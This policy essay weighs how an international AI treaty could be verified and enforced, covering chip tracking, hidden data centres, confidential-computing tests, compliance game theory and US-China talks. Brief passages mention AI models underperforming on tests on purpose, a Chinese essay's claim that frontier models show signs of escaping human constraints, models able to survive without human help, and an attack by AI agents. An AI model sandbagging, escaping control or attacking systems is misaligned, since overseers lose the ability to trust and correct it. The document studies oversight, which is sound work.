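An international approval rule could let a government hold back its rivals by finding endless faults in their applications. Suppose ten states each have a veto, and each has a 10% chance of blocking a harmless run for selfish reasons. If they decide independently, only

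0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

of harmless runs would go ahead. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran a committee called CoCom, whose members needed unanimous consent to export certain listed technologies to communist countries. European governments often suspected Washington of blocking their sales for commercial reasons, and these were allies. China and the United States would have more reason for suspicion.

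States that need each other's permission might avoid refusing it unfairly, for fear of retaliation. But they could also agree to approve each other's dangerous runs. Certifying whole countries avoids most of this, because no foreign government votes on a particular run. A country could still manipulate the certification, so the treaty should list the permitted reasons for refusing it and require more than one state to agree to a refusal. However, states would again have to trust one another's regulators not to favour their own companies.

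Secret projects are a harder problem for a rule that requires approval than for one that requires only notice. A state gives up little by announcing a run that it is allowed to carry out anyway, but it has a strong reason to hide a run that it expects to be refused. Trager and colleagues exclude AI that states build for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence, arguing that private companies do most frontier development and that military agreements will take longer. That was a reasonable place to begin in 2023, but it means that a government could refuse a company's application on safety grounds and then carry out the same run in a military laboratory.

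A licensing rule with that exemption would still restrain ordinary commercial competition, which drives most large runs today. It would do much less to restrain a determined government, and law-abiding companies would fall behind any secret project. The stricter the rule, the more its members lose if somebody cheats. States could therefore accept a duty to give notice of large runs while they are still poor at detecting hidden ones, but they would be unwise to accept a ban like Scher and colleagues' before they can monitor the chips.

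## How could one state check that another is keeping the rules?

Counting chips could help states enforce a limit on training, but it wouldn't show whether a company guards its weights or reports its accidents. What a foreign government would need to see depends on the rule:

| Rule | What an outsider would have to see | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the weights | Who can reach the weights, and how the defences hold up in test attacks | The company's systems, staff and audits |
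| Test before release | The results, and proof that the tested model is the one in use | The model |
| Warn of dangers | What the developer knew, and when | Internal records, staff, victims' computers |
| Declare large runs | Every cluster of chips big enough for such a run, and what it was doing | Chips and data centres |
| Stay below a limit | The true size of declared runs, and the absence of hidden ones | Chips, data centres and training records |

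A state needs some access to the developer to check security, testing or warnings. For security, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests relying on whistleblowers, since most employees would notice if the promised precautions were missing from their daily work. For testing, inspectors could record a hash of the tested model's weights (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file) and compare it with the hash of the model on the company's servers. A failure to warn is harder to prove because inspectors must show that the developer knew of the danger.

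Inspectors also need to know about hardware to check rules on training runs. Baker and colleagues divide the work into four tasks: checking that declared work is what the developer says it is, that it obeys the rules, that declared data centres do no other large-scale work, and that there are no undeclared data centres. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 90% of the violations covered by three of these checks but only 20% of those covered by the fourth, their chance of catching a careful cheat is about 20%.

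### Counting and locating chips

Most proposals start with chips because they are physical objects that, unlike data and algorithms, nobody can copy, and because they come from very few factories. According to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Only three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore argues that tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre is feasible today.

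Chips already sold are harder to trace. According to the same paper, Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. By the paper's estimate, investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. These are probably scattered among many owners, but if they were all in one place and as fast as Nvidia's H100, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days.

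An exporter can check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within t seconds can be no further away than

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing needs at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A faster reply shows that the chip is closer. A slow one proves little, because the network may simply be congested.

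*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method doesn't work on chips in transit or in storage, and a capable smuggler might interfere with the signals or take over a server.

American politicians and companies still disagree about whether checking the location of exported chips is practical. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require such checks on advanced chips. The American chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's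 staff told him privately that the company could do the checks. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, though it has confirmed that it is developing location-checking technology.

Inspectors can also visit sites in person, although that is slow and expensive. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro sent servers to China, then deceived inspectors with dummy servers carrying copied serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines run.

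Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a cheaper check that nobody uses yet. An authority would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner a day or two to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy. If the owner has secretly moved a fraction f of its chips, a request for k of them will include at least one missing chip with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5% of the chips are missing, a request to see 60 chosen at random has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The disruption would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 chips found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

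### Finding hidden data centres

Inspectors who visit only the places a state declares can miss the main violation. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on declared nuclear sites and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency now considers everything it can learn about a country.

Satellites can find a large AI data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a trial in which software searched satellite images and found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

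Whether this is good enough depends on the limit states want to enforce. The table combines the paper's findings with the time each cluster would need for a training run, assuming the chips reach 40% of their peak speed.

| Hidden chips (H100) | Could outsiders find them? | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, unless the owner hides them very well | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |
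| 10,000 | Usually, unless the owner tries to hide them | 3 days | 1 month | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | Rarely | 1 month | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 100 | Almost never | 9½ months | 8 years | 79 years |

States could use satellites to enforce a training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP fairly well, but not a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 hidden chips could exceed in a month. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lower limit and would supplement satellites with supply records, electricity data, short-notice inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

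Electricity records are also ambiguous, because aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines draw a steady load day and night, as data centres do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. A regulator should use power monitoring to decide what to investigate, not as proof of a violation.

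### Checking what the chips did

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. The UN advisers suggest that these companies could refuse large amounts of computing power to any developer that has not given notice of its training run. This would work for developers that rent their chips, but a company like Google, which trains its models in its own data centres, would be checking its own compliance.

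Software can help by identifying training runs from patterns in power use and network traffic. In one set of experiments it was 95% accurate, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Even software that is 95% accurate can produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs and the software misjudges 5% of each kind. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

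Inspectors who need stronger evidence can check a training run by repeating parts of it:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, records which data came next, and gives the inspectors a hash of each record so that it can't change them later.
2. After the run, the inspectors choose some intervals between saved copies at random.
3. They repeat the training for those intervals on a computer both sides trust, and check that they get the same weights, allowing for small rounding differences.

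The formula for missing chips also applies here. If the developer falsified 5% of 1,000 intervals, repeating 60 of them would have a 95% chance of exposing the falsification and would take about 6% of the original run's computation. However, researchers have not yet developed a version of this check that is both efficient and provably secure.

Repeating a run confirms what the developer declared but can't reveal extra work on the same chips. Inspectors would have to estimate how much computation the data centre could have done, for example from power meters, and compare that with the declared total. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A 5% error in the estimate would leave 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP unaccounted for, enough to train a model above the EU's threshold. Inspectors therefore need much more precise measurements at very large data centres than at small ones.

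### Devices that rivals could trust

Engineers could attach monitoring devices to existing chips. A network tap would copy the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure the chips' power use. Alternatively, manufacturers could build monitoring into future chips. One design puts a small "guarantee processor" next to each AI chip in a sealed case, where it counts operations and checks whatever goes in or out. If somebody opens the case, the processor erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip.

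Baker and colleagues think chip features, network taps and sensors could each eventually provide a largely independent check. But they expect cheats could get around all three until researchers solve a long list of problems. Experts disagree widely about how long that will take. Estimates in the UN brief range from two years and tens of millions of dollars for production at scale to "total impossibility".

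*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the readiness of 20 methods and finds that the least developed are generally those a treaty would need most. Governments can already use cloud records, trade data and inspections. Reliable meters inside chips might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work started at the end of 2026, they would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

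A government with a good laboratory can probably defeat the protections on any single chip it owns, but opening thousands one by one would be slow and leave traces. The paper therefore recommends seals that show evidence of tampering, like those the IAEA uses, rather than trying to make chips tamper-proof.

Rivals would also have to believe that the device contained no hidden flaw. In *Part III* of a series on guarantee processors, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recall suspicions that America's National Security Agency had deliberately weakened encryption standards. They suggest that states design the device together and justify every choice to one another. If that fails, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever their outputs differed.

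Inspectors would then have to watch the factories and take random samples. If they examine one device in every 1,000, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one sabotaged device when there are 1,000 of them, but only a 10% chance when there are 100. Sampling would therefore protect better against a large illegal training run, which needs many chips, than against the theft of a model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

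### Staff and spies

Baker and colleagues list three more checks that depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. All three can expose violations of any rule in the first table, and states could start using them without new technology.

Whistleblowers are most useful for exposing large projects. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. A project with 500 such people would have a 92% chance of exposure, compared with 22% for a project with 50. A government can lower these odds by choosing loyal staff and threatening the rest. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. A treaty could oblige states to let staff speak confidentially to inspectors, and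 other members could offer asylum to those who do, but the treaty could not reliably protect people who stayed in their own country.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission, which makes them valuable in the early years of a treaty. But a government may be unable to publish its evidence without revealing the source, and other members may suspect it of inventing the accusation. It could instead ask inspectors to visit a particular site, where they might find evidence that everyone can see.

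### Proving a fact without revealing the model

Giving inspectors more access also gives them more opportunity to steal secrets, a problem the UN advisers call the "transparency-security tradeoff". Even a list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. But unlike a list of bases, which doesn't let anyone build a missile, stolen model weights are ready to use.

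Confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips, could let a foreign inspector test a model without seeing it:

1. Both sides read and approve a program that will run the test.
2. The developer supplies the encrypted model, and the inspector supplies encrypted test questions.
3. The chip decrypts both in a protected area that neither side can read, and runs the program.
4. Only the result comes out, with a digital signature showing that the approved program produced it.

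The developer can't prepare for the questions, and the inspector can't copy the weights. If the program can output only "pass" or "fail", each test reveals one bit of information about the model. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

Current chips are not ready to protect a frontier model from a hostile state. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the protection on graphics chips does not yet cover jobs that run across many chips, and researchers have repeatedly broken similar features on ordinary processors. The UN advisers doubt that such protection could withstand every state attacker. They also suggest neutral data centres, which rival states would build and guard together. A neutral centre would require less new technology, but developers would have to bring their most valuable files to a building where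 their rivals also worked.

Neither approach could prove that a model is safe. Either could show that a model scored below 20% on an agreed hacking test, but not whether the test was any good or whether the model underperformed on purpose. According to the UN brief, existing techniques for understanding models' inner workings are not reliable enough to settle such questions.

### The closing window

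All this may get harder over time. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether to do so. The paper lists 15 ways this could happen and classes five as almost impossible to reverse: progress in algorithms, a fundamentally new way of building AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of models that can survive without human help.

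The spread of hardware is one reason checking is becoming harder. Most AI computing power is still in a few large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and smuggled chips leave few records. States that expect a ban might also stockpile chips before it begins.

Developers are also learning to train models across distant sites, which would reduce the need for large clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, and it is unclear whether the method can produce models that match them.

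Better algorithms have the largest effect. If they improve at Ho's rate of tenfold a year, then in two years 1,000 hidden chips could take a month to train a model that would take them eight years today. Inspectors who can find clusters of 10,000 chips today would then have to find much smaller ones.

Barnett is most worried about a dangerous model that already exists. Training such a model takes a very large cluster, but running it takes only a few chips. Ordinary training also leaves copies of the weights on many machines. Even if a state deleted every copy, it could not reliably prove this to its rivals.

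There is good evidence that these trends exist, but little about when they would make restraint impossible. Barnett says that nobody knows when that would happen and treats this as a reason to act early. It is also a reason not to be too confident that it will happen soon, especially while so few factories make advanced chips. The argument matters most for strict limits on training. Barnett accepts that lighter rules, such as legal liability or reports from companies on their safety frameworks, may not need comprehensive monitoring.

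Several of Barnett's recommendations would be useful even if governments never wanted a ban. Governments could record where chips are, pay for research on monitoring, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. Renting would make chips easier to track, but it would also make those buyers more dependent on a few large companies, most of them American.

### What happens to a state that cheats?

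Inspectors will often find evidence that is suspicious but not conclusive, such as a data centre using more power than its declared work should need. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps: a request for an explanation, a focused investigation, closer monitoring, a pause in work at the site and then partial penalties. A state that refuses inspection should expect the others to assume it is breaking the rules.

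If a company breaks the rule, its own government should normally punish it with fines or stop orders like those in the FRONTIER Act. The government's response also helps other states judge whether it was involved. A government is probably acting in good faith if it reports and penalises a violation on its own territory, but probably not if it must have known and kept quiet.

Members can also stop selling chips to a country that cheats. The United States already restricts sales to China. A bill in Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell processors for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two related bills to the annual defence bill.

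Denying chips is a strong penalty for a country that can't make its own, but the threat gives China no reason to comply with a treaty if it can't buy the best chips whether or not it joins. American negotiators could offer to lift the export ban in return for inspections, if Congress let them. Strict controls also encourage a rival to build its own chip industry, which would eventually weaken both the penalty and the tracking of new chips. China can't cut off America's chips, but it can restrict exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, as it did in 2025.

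Some engineers want chips that stop working, or slow to about 1% of their speed, unless an authority regularly renews their licence. This would let states act within days and affect chips already sold. But few governments would let a foreign power switch off computers in their hospitals and banks. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had tracking or shut-off features. Nvidia denied that they did. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown would reduce the danger of abuse, although rival states could then block shutdowns to protect their friends.

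None of these penalties would easily force the United States or China to obey. The IAEA refers serious nuclear violations to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. Scher and colleagues would allow members to disrupt a dangerous project if sanctions failed, but an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war.

Powerful states sometimes correct a violation to get something else they want. In 1983, American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where a 1972 treaty on missile defence did not allow one. The United States said it would sign no new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The six-year delay did little harm because the radar never came into operation.

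Inspectors would have little time to detect a secret training run. If other states discover the run only after it ends, the cheating state already has the model, and they can do little except resume their own training. A large enough cluster can finish a run in a month, so a yearly inspection could easily come too late. The IAEA faces the same problem with plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which a state could turn into a weapon within weeks, so it aims to detect diversion of such material, if unirradiated, within one month.

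## Would states agree to such rules, and on what terms?

Two rival governments can both want a rule and still fail to adopt it, because each fears that it will keep the rule while the other breaks it. Suppose states A and B are considering a limit on the size of training runs. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff and then B's, compared with having no agreement. The numbers are invented.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks it |
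|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | −6, 1 |
| A breaks it | 1, −6 | 0, 0 |

If both states keep the limit, each gains 3 because neither has to race a reckless rival. If only one keeps it, that state loses 6 because the other can build a much stronger model. The state that breaks the limit gains only 1, because it gets ahead but the world becomes more dangerous for it too.

Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will keep the rule, and L the loss from being bound alone. On average, keeping the rule is worth 3p − L(1 − p) to A, and breaking it is worth p. Keeping it is better when

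p > L / (L + 2)

With L at 6, A has to be more than 75% sure of B. Lighter rules require much less trust:

| Rule | Loss from being bound alone | How sure A must be of B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the weights | None, since A benefits anyway | Not at all |
| Report incidents | 0.5 | 20% |
| Give notice of large runs | 1 | 33% |
| Get approval for large runs | 4 | 67% |
| Stay below a training limit | 6 | 75% |

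The table keeps the other payoffs the same in every row, although a warning system would prevent less harm than a limit and so bring a smaller gain. The important figure is the loss relative to the gain. Stopping training alone may leave a state permanently behind, which is a larger loss than the embarrassment of reporting an accident alone.

However, a government that thinks a secret lead is worth more than the shared gain, say 4 instead of 1, will break the limit even if it is certain that the other side will comply, unless it expects to be caught and punished. A government will value a lead highly if its leaders expect the winner of the race to dominate the world, but it has little reason to cheat if they expect the winner to lose control of its own model.

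### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, then quotes him as saying "we oppose any form of robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reports that sentence as opposing "globalist" regulation.

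The one-word difference matters for a treaty because a president who opposes robust regulation would reject a strict agreement with any country, while one who opposes globalist regulation might still accept a deal with Beijing that left out the UN. Trump's earlier remarks fit either reading. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he posted that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

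Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, says Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It doesn't mention any agreed guardrails. The "minimum guardrails" in BigGo Finance's headline come only from Trump's NBC interview. The next day, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Trump went a little further and said he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". The claim of an agreement therefore rests on Trump's remarks, and neither leader has said what developers would have to do.

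Trump had made a similar claim in May. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reports that he called them "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", and that the two sides signed nothing. Still, vague talks sometimes produce results. The two governments agreed on their incident channel four months later.

States may also use the same words for different things. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two accounts of the May summit. Both used the phrase "strategic stability", but Washington presented the summit as a set of deals and Beijing presented it as a doctrine. The two governments could easily interpret "human control" differently too. One might take it to require an off switch, and the other political control over what models say.

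Chips are the most obvious thing to trade. According to Roytburg, looser American export controls were among Xi's main requests in September. But AsiaOne quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy, because it is building its own supply. If Chinese chips improve, the American offer will lose value, so Washington has some reason to bargain early. Bessent doesn't seem to agree, as he argued that a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

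### China's planned law and the *Qiushi* essay

China has rules for particular AI services but no general AI law. *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet Caixin, reports that the state planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, says the law would cover data, computing power, algorithms and key applications, and that safety standards would apply from development onwards. Officials gave no timetable. China could use the law to carry out a treaty's duties if it does regulate computing power and development. If it deals mainly with content and applications, as most current rules do, China would need another law before it could carry out those duties.

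Two weeks later, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an unusually direct warning. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"; 青原, 2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to a post by jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that some readers take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down.

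If Chinese leaders share that fear, they should value a secret lead less, which would make a limit easier to negotiate. But most of the essay's proposals are much milder than its warning. 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), the version of these proposals on the journal's website, supports "red lines" for safety but opposes a single regulatory model for all countries. It proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and leaving harder ones until trust has grown.

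Joint flood forecasts are worth having, but states learn little from them about whether a rival would keep a training limit, because neither side has a reason to cheat on a forecast. States learn more when a rival keeps a promise it has reason to break. An honest report of an embarrassing accident would be better evidence of a rival's reliability than many shared weather projects.

The essay gives a good reason to start with rules on warnings. It says that in 2026 a single flaw in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries, and that incompatible national rules on reporting such flaws delayed the response. In such a case, China would benefit from a common reporting rule whether or not it trusted the United States on anything else.

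### Europe and the countries without frontier developers

The European Union has less reason to worry about being bound alone, because its AI Act already binds companies that sell there. CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider range of harms than any current American state law. A treaty with similar duties would cost European companies little and would impose some of the same costs on their competitors. The EU would be less willing to accept a ban on training models beyond today's frontier, since that could leave European developers permanently behind.

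European governments have also shown how much negotiators have to concede to reach agreement. In September 2024 the EU, the United Kingdom and the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the first binding international treaty on AI. Negotiators won broad support by exempting national security and letting each member choose how to apply the principles to private companies. A treaty on frontier development that left out either national security or private companies would miss most of what it was meant to regulate.

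Countries without frontier developers worry about access to the technology. According to World Bank figures cited by 青原, a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Pakistan's foreign minister told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", Roytburg reports. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China offers these countries shared technology, often as open-weight models. It would be hard to persuade them to join a safety treaty that restricted open weights and offered nothing in return.

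### What the UN can produce

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which is supposed to summarize policy-relevant evidence each year without recommending policies. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and researchers, planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Its co-chairs write a summary of the discussion, so governments do not have to negotiate a text. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

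Neither can adopt a rule, and states disagreed even over the panel's membership. When the General Assembly approved the 40 experts in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel could still be useful to negotiators. For example, states that distrust each other's laboratories might accept its estimate of how fast training is becoming more efficient, and a treaty could then use that estimate to adjust its thresholds.

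The Security Council has more power, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. In September it heard from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and from Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the scientific panel. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check one another's promises, and after that a global alert system. By the reasoning above, the alerts could come much earlier because they require little trust.

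### A few states or all of them?

Baker sees a trade-off between a quick agreement among a few states and a slower one with global support. The small group could take two forms, and they would work very differently:

| Members | Speed | Legitimacy | Leakage (what escapes the rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and its allies | Fastest | Weak outside the group | All of China's developers |
| All countries with frontier developers | Slower, because rivals must agree | Weak at first | Little, until other countries can train such models |
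| Every country | Possibly a decade or more | Strong | Least, if members enforce the rules |

An agreement among allies would help them share tests and protect model weights. It would not reduce the fear described in the first table, because the main rival would not be bound by it. It would also confirm the complaint in *Qiushi* that some countries form exclusive "clubs" and bypass the UN.

A universal treaty might arrive too late. Baker notes that states took more than ten years to get from the first UN discussions of nuclear supervision to the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A compute threshold proposed at the start of talks that long would be useless by the end.

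The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water is an example of the middle course. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had argued for years about a complete ban, mainly over inspections. They then agreed to leave out underground tests, which were the hardest to check from abroad, and finished the text in less than two weeks. They opened the treaty to all countries, and more than 120 eventually joined. But France and China refused to join, and China continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

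France and China could test nuclear weapons without help from the test ban treaty's members. Training a frontier model outside an AI treaty would be harder, because it would take a very large number of advanced chips from a few suppliers. Leakage to countries outside the treaty should therefore be small at first if the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan all cooperate. It would grow as chips spread and training became cheaper.

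Baker recommends that a small group of states commit to a global agreement and admit any state that accepts the controls. The precedent is a 1990 accord in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons and to work towards a worldwide ban. The accord never took effect, but states completed the Chemical Weapons Convention within three years, and nearly every country now belongs to it. The founders of an AI agreement would also need to let newcomers help set later thresholds. Otherwise, newcomers would have to accept whatever the founders decided.

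### What the nuclear bargain delivered

States with no frontier developer give up little today by agreeing to guard model weights or give notice of large training runs. They would give up much more by accepting a permanent training limit, since they would be promising never to catch up. Baker suggests a "dual mandate", in which the leading countries share the benefits of AI with states that keep the rules. This is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology, and all members agreed to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

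Most countries that joined the treaty without nuclear weapons have kept their promise not to build them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Of those nine, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iraq and Libya ran secret programmes while they were members, but neither produced a weapon. The treaty is probably only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, because American security guarantees also persuaded several allies not to build their own.

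The nuclear powers' record on sharing nuclear technology is mixed. The International Atomic Energy Agency has helped many countries use nuclear methods in medicine, farming and energy. But in 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporters responded by tightening their controls. Many developing countries saw the tighter controls as a retreat from the bargain. In 2008 the exporters exempted India from a central restriction, which gave a country that had never joined the treaty much of what members had been promised.

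The disarmament promise has been the greatest disappointment. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, but all five nuclear powers the treaty recognises still have their weapons and are modernising them. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty to ban nuclear weapons. None of the nuclear powers has joined it.

An AI treaty should therefore make its promises specific enough to check. "Sharing the benefits" is as easy to evade as "negotiating in good faith". The leading states could instead promise:

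- a fixed amount of computing power each year for members' universities and public services
- access to leading models on the same terms as domestic customers
- early access to defensive tools before a model with strong hacking skills goes on sale
- training for officials, and a vote on changes to the thresholds

Sharing access to a model is safer than sharing a reactor, because the developer can keep the weights and cut off a country that breaks the rules. That control also makes the offer less attractive to recipients. When the American government stopped Fable 5, customers everywhere lost it without a hearing. Members would want a promise that suppliers could withdraw access only for a proven violation or a stated safety reason, and perhaps a second supplier in another country.

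The offer of defensive tools may matter most. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models against the attack by OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked it. The team used an open Chinese model instead, according to Roytburg. Countries that can't count on American tools in an emergency will resist a treaty that takes away open models.

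The Montreal Protocol is a better model for paying the costs. It gave developing countries extra time, and richer members have paid more than $4 billion into a fund to help them comply. It also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. An AI treaty could likewise pay for security at data centres in poorer member states and let chip suppliers sell freely only to members.

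### How a treaty would reach a company

Governments would sign the treaty, not companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, so each government would have to turn its promises into duties for its own companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which regulates a large private industry, shows how this can be done. Each member must ban the forbidden activities on its territory and by its citizens abroad, attach criminal penalties, and name a national authority to deal with the convention's international organisation. Companies that handle listed chemicals report to the national authority, which passes the information to the organisation, and some companies have to admit foreign inspectors.

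Applying a treaty's rules to companies can take years after a government joins. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and international inspections of American chemical companies began only in 2000. An AI treaty should require members to pass their laws before it takes effect for them. Otherwise, a state could enjoy the treaty's benefits before its companies had to follow the rules.

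In the United States, a formal treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make some agreements alone, but the next president can often cancel them as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rule. Congress could avoid part of the problem by first passing a law such as the FRONTIER Act. American negotiators could then commit to rules that American companies already had to follow.

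A government's commitments may also not cover everything its companies can do. A developer could move a training run to a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty, or rent computers there. The rules should therefore apply to a state's companies abroad as well as to activity on its territory, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules apply to citizens abroad. They should also explicitly cover state laboratories and military contractors, which national laws on companies often exempt.

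### Common rules without a treaty

Countries could achieve some of this without negotiating, by passing similar laws. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six American state laws and bills, the EU's Code of Practice and the voluntary commitments that 20 companies have made since the 2024 Seoul summit. All nine have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. Nearly all also require security for weights and systems. A company operating in California and Europe can already use much of the same paperwork in both.

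The heavier duties have not spread as widely. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and CSIS finds that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement. New York and California removed compulsory outside evaluation from their bills before the governors signed them, but Illinois has kept it. The laws also differ on which models they cover and how much harm counts as catastrophic. Lawmakers seem to be converging on rules that match what leading companies already do, which are easy to agree on but change less.

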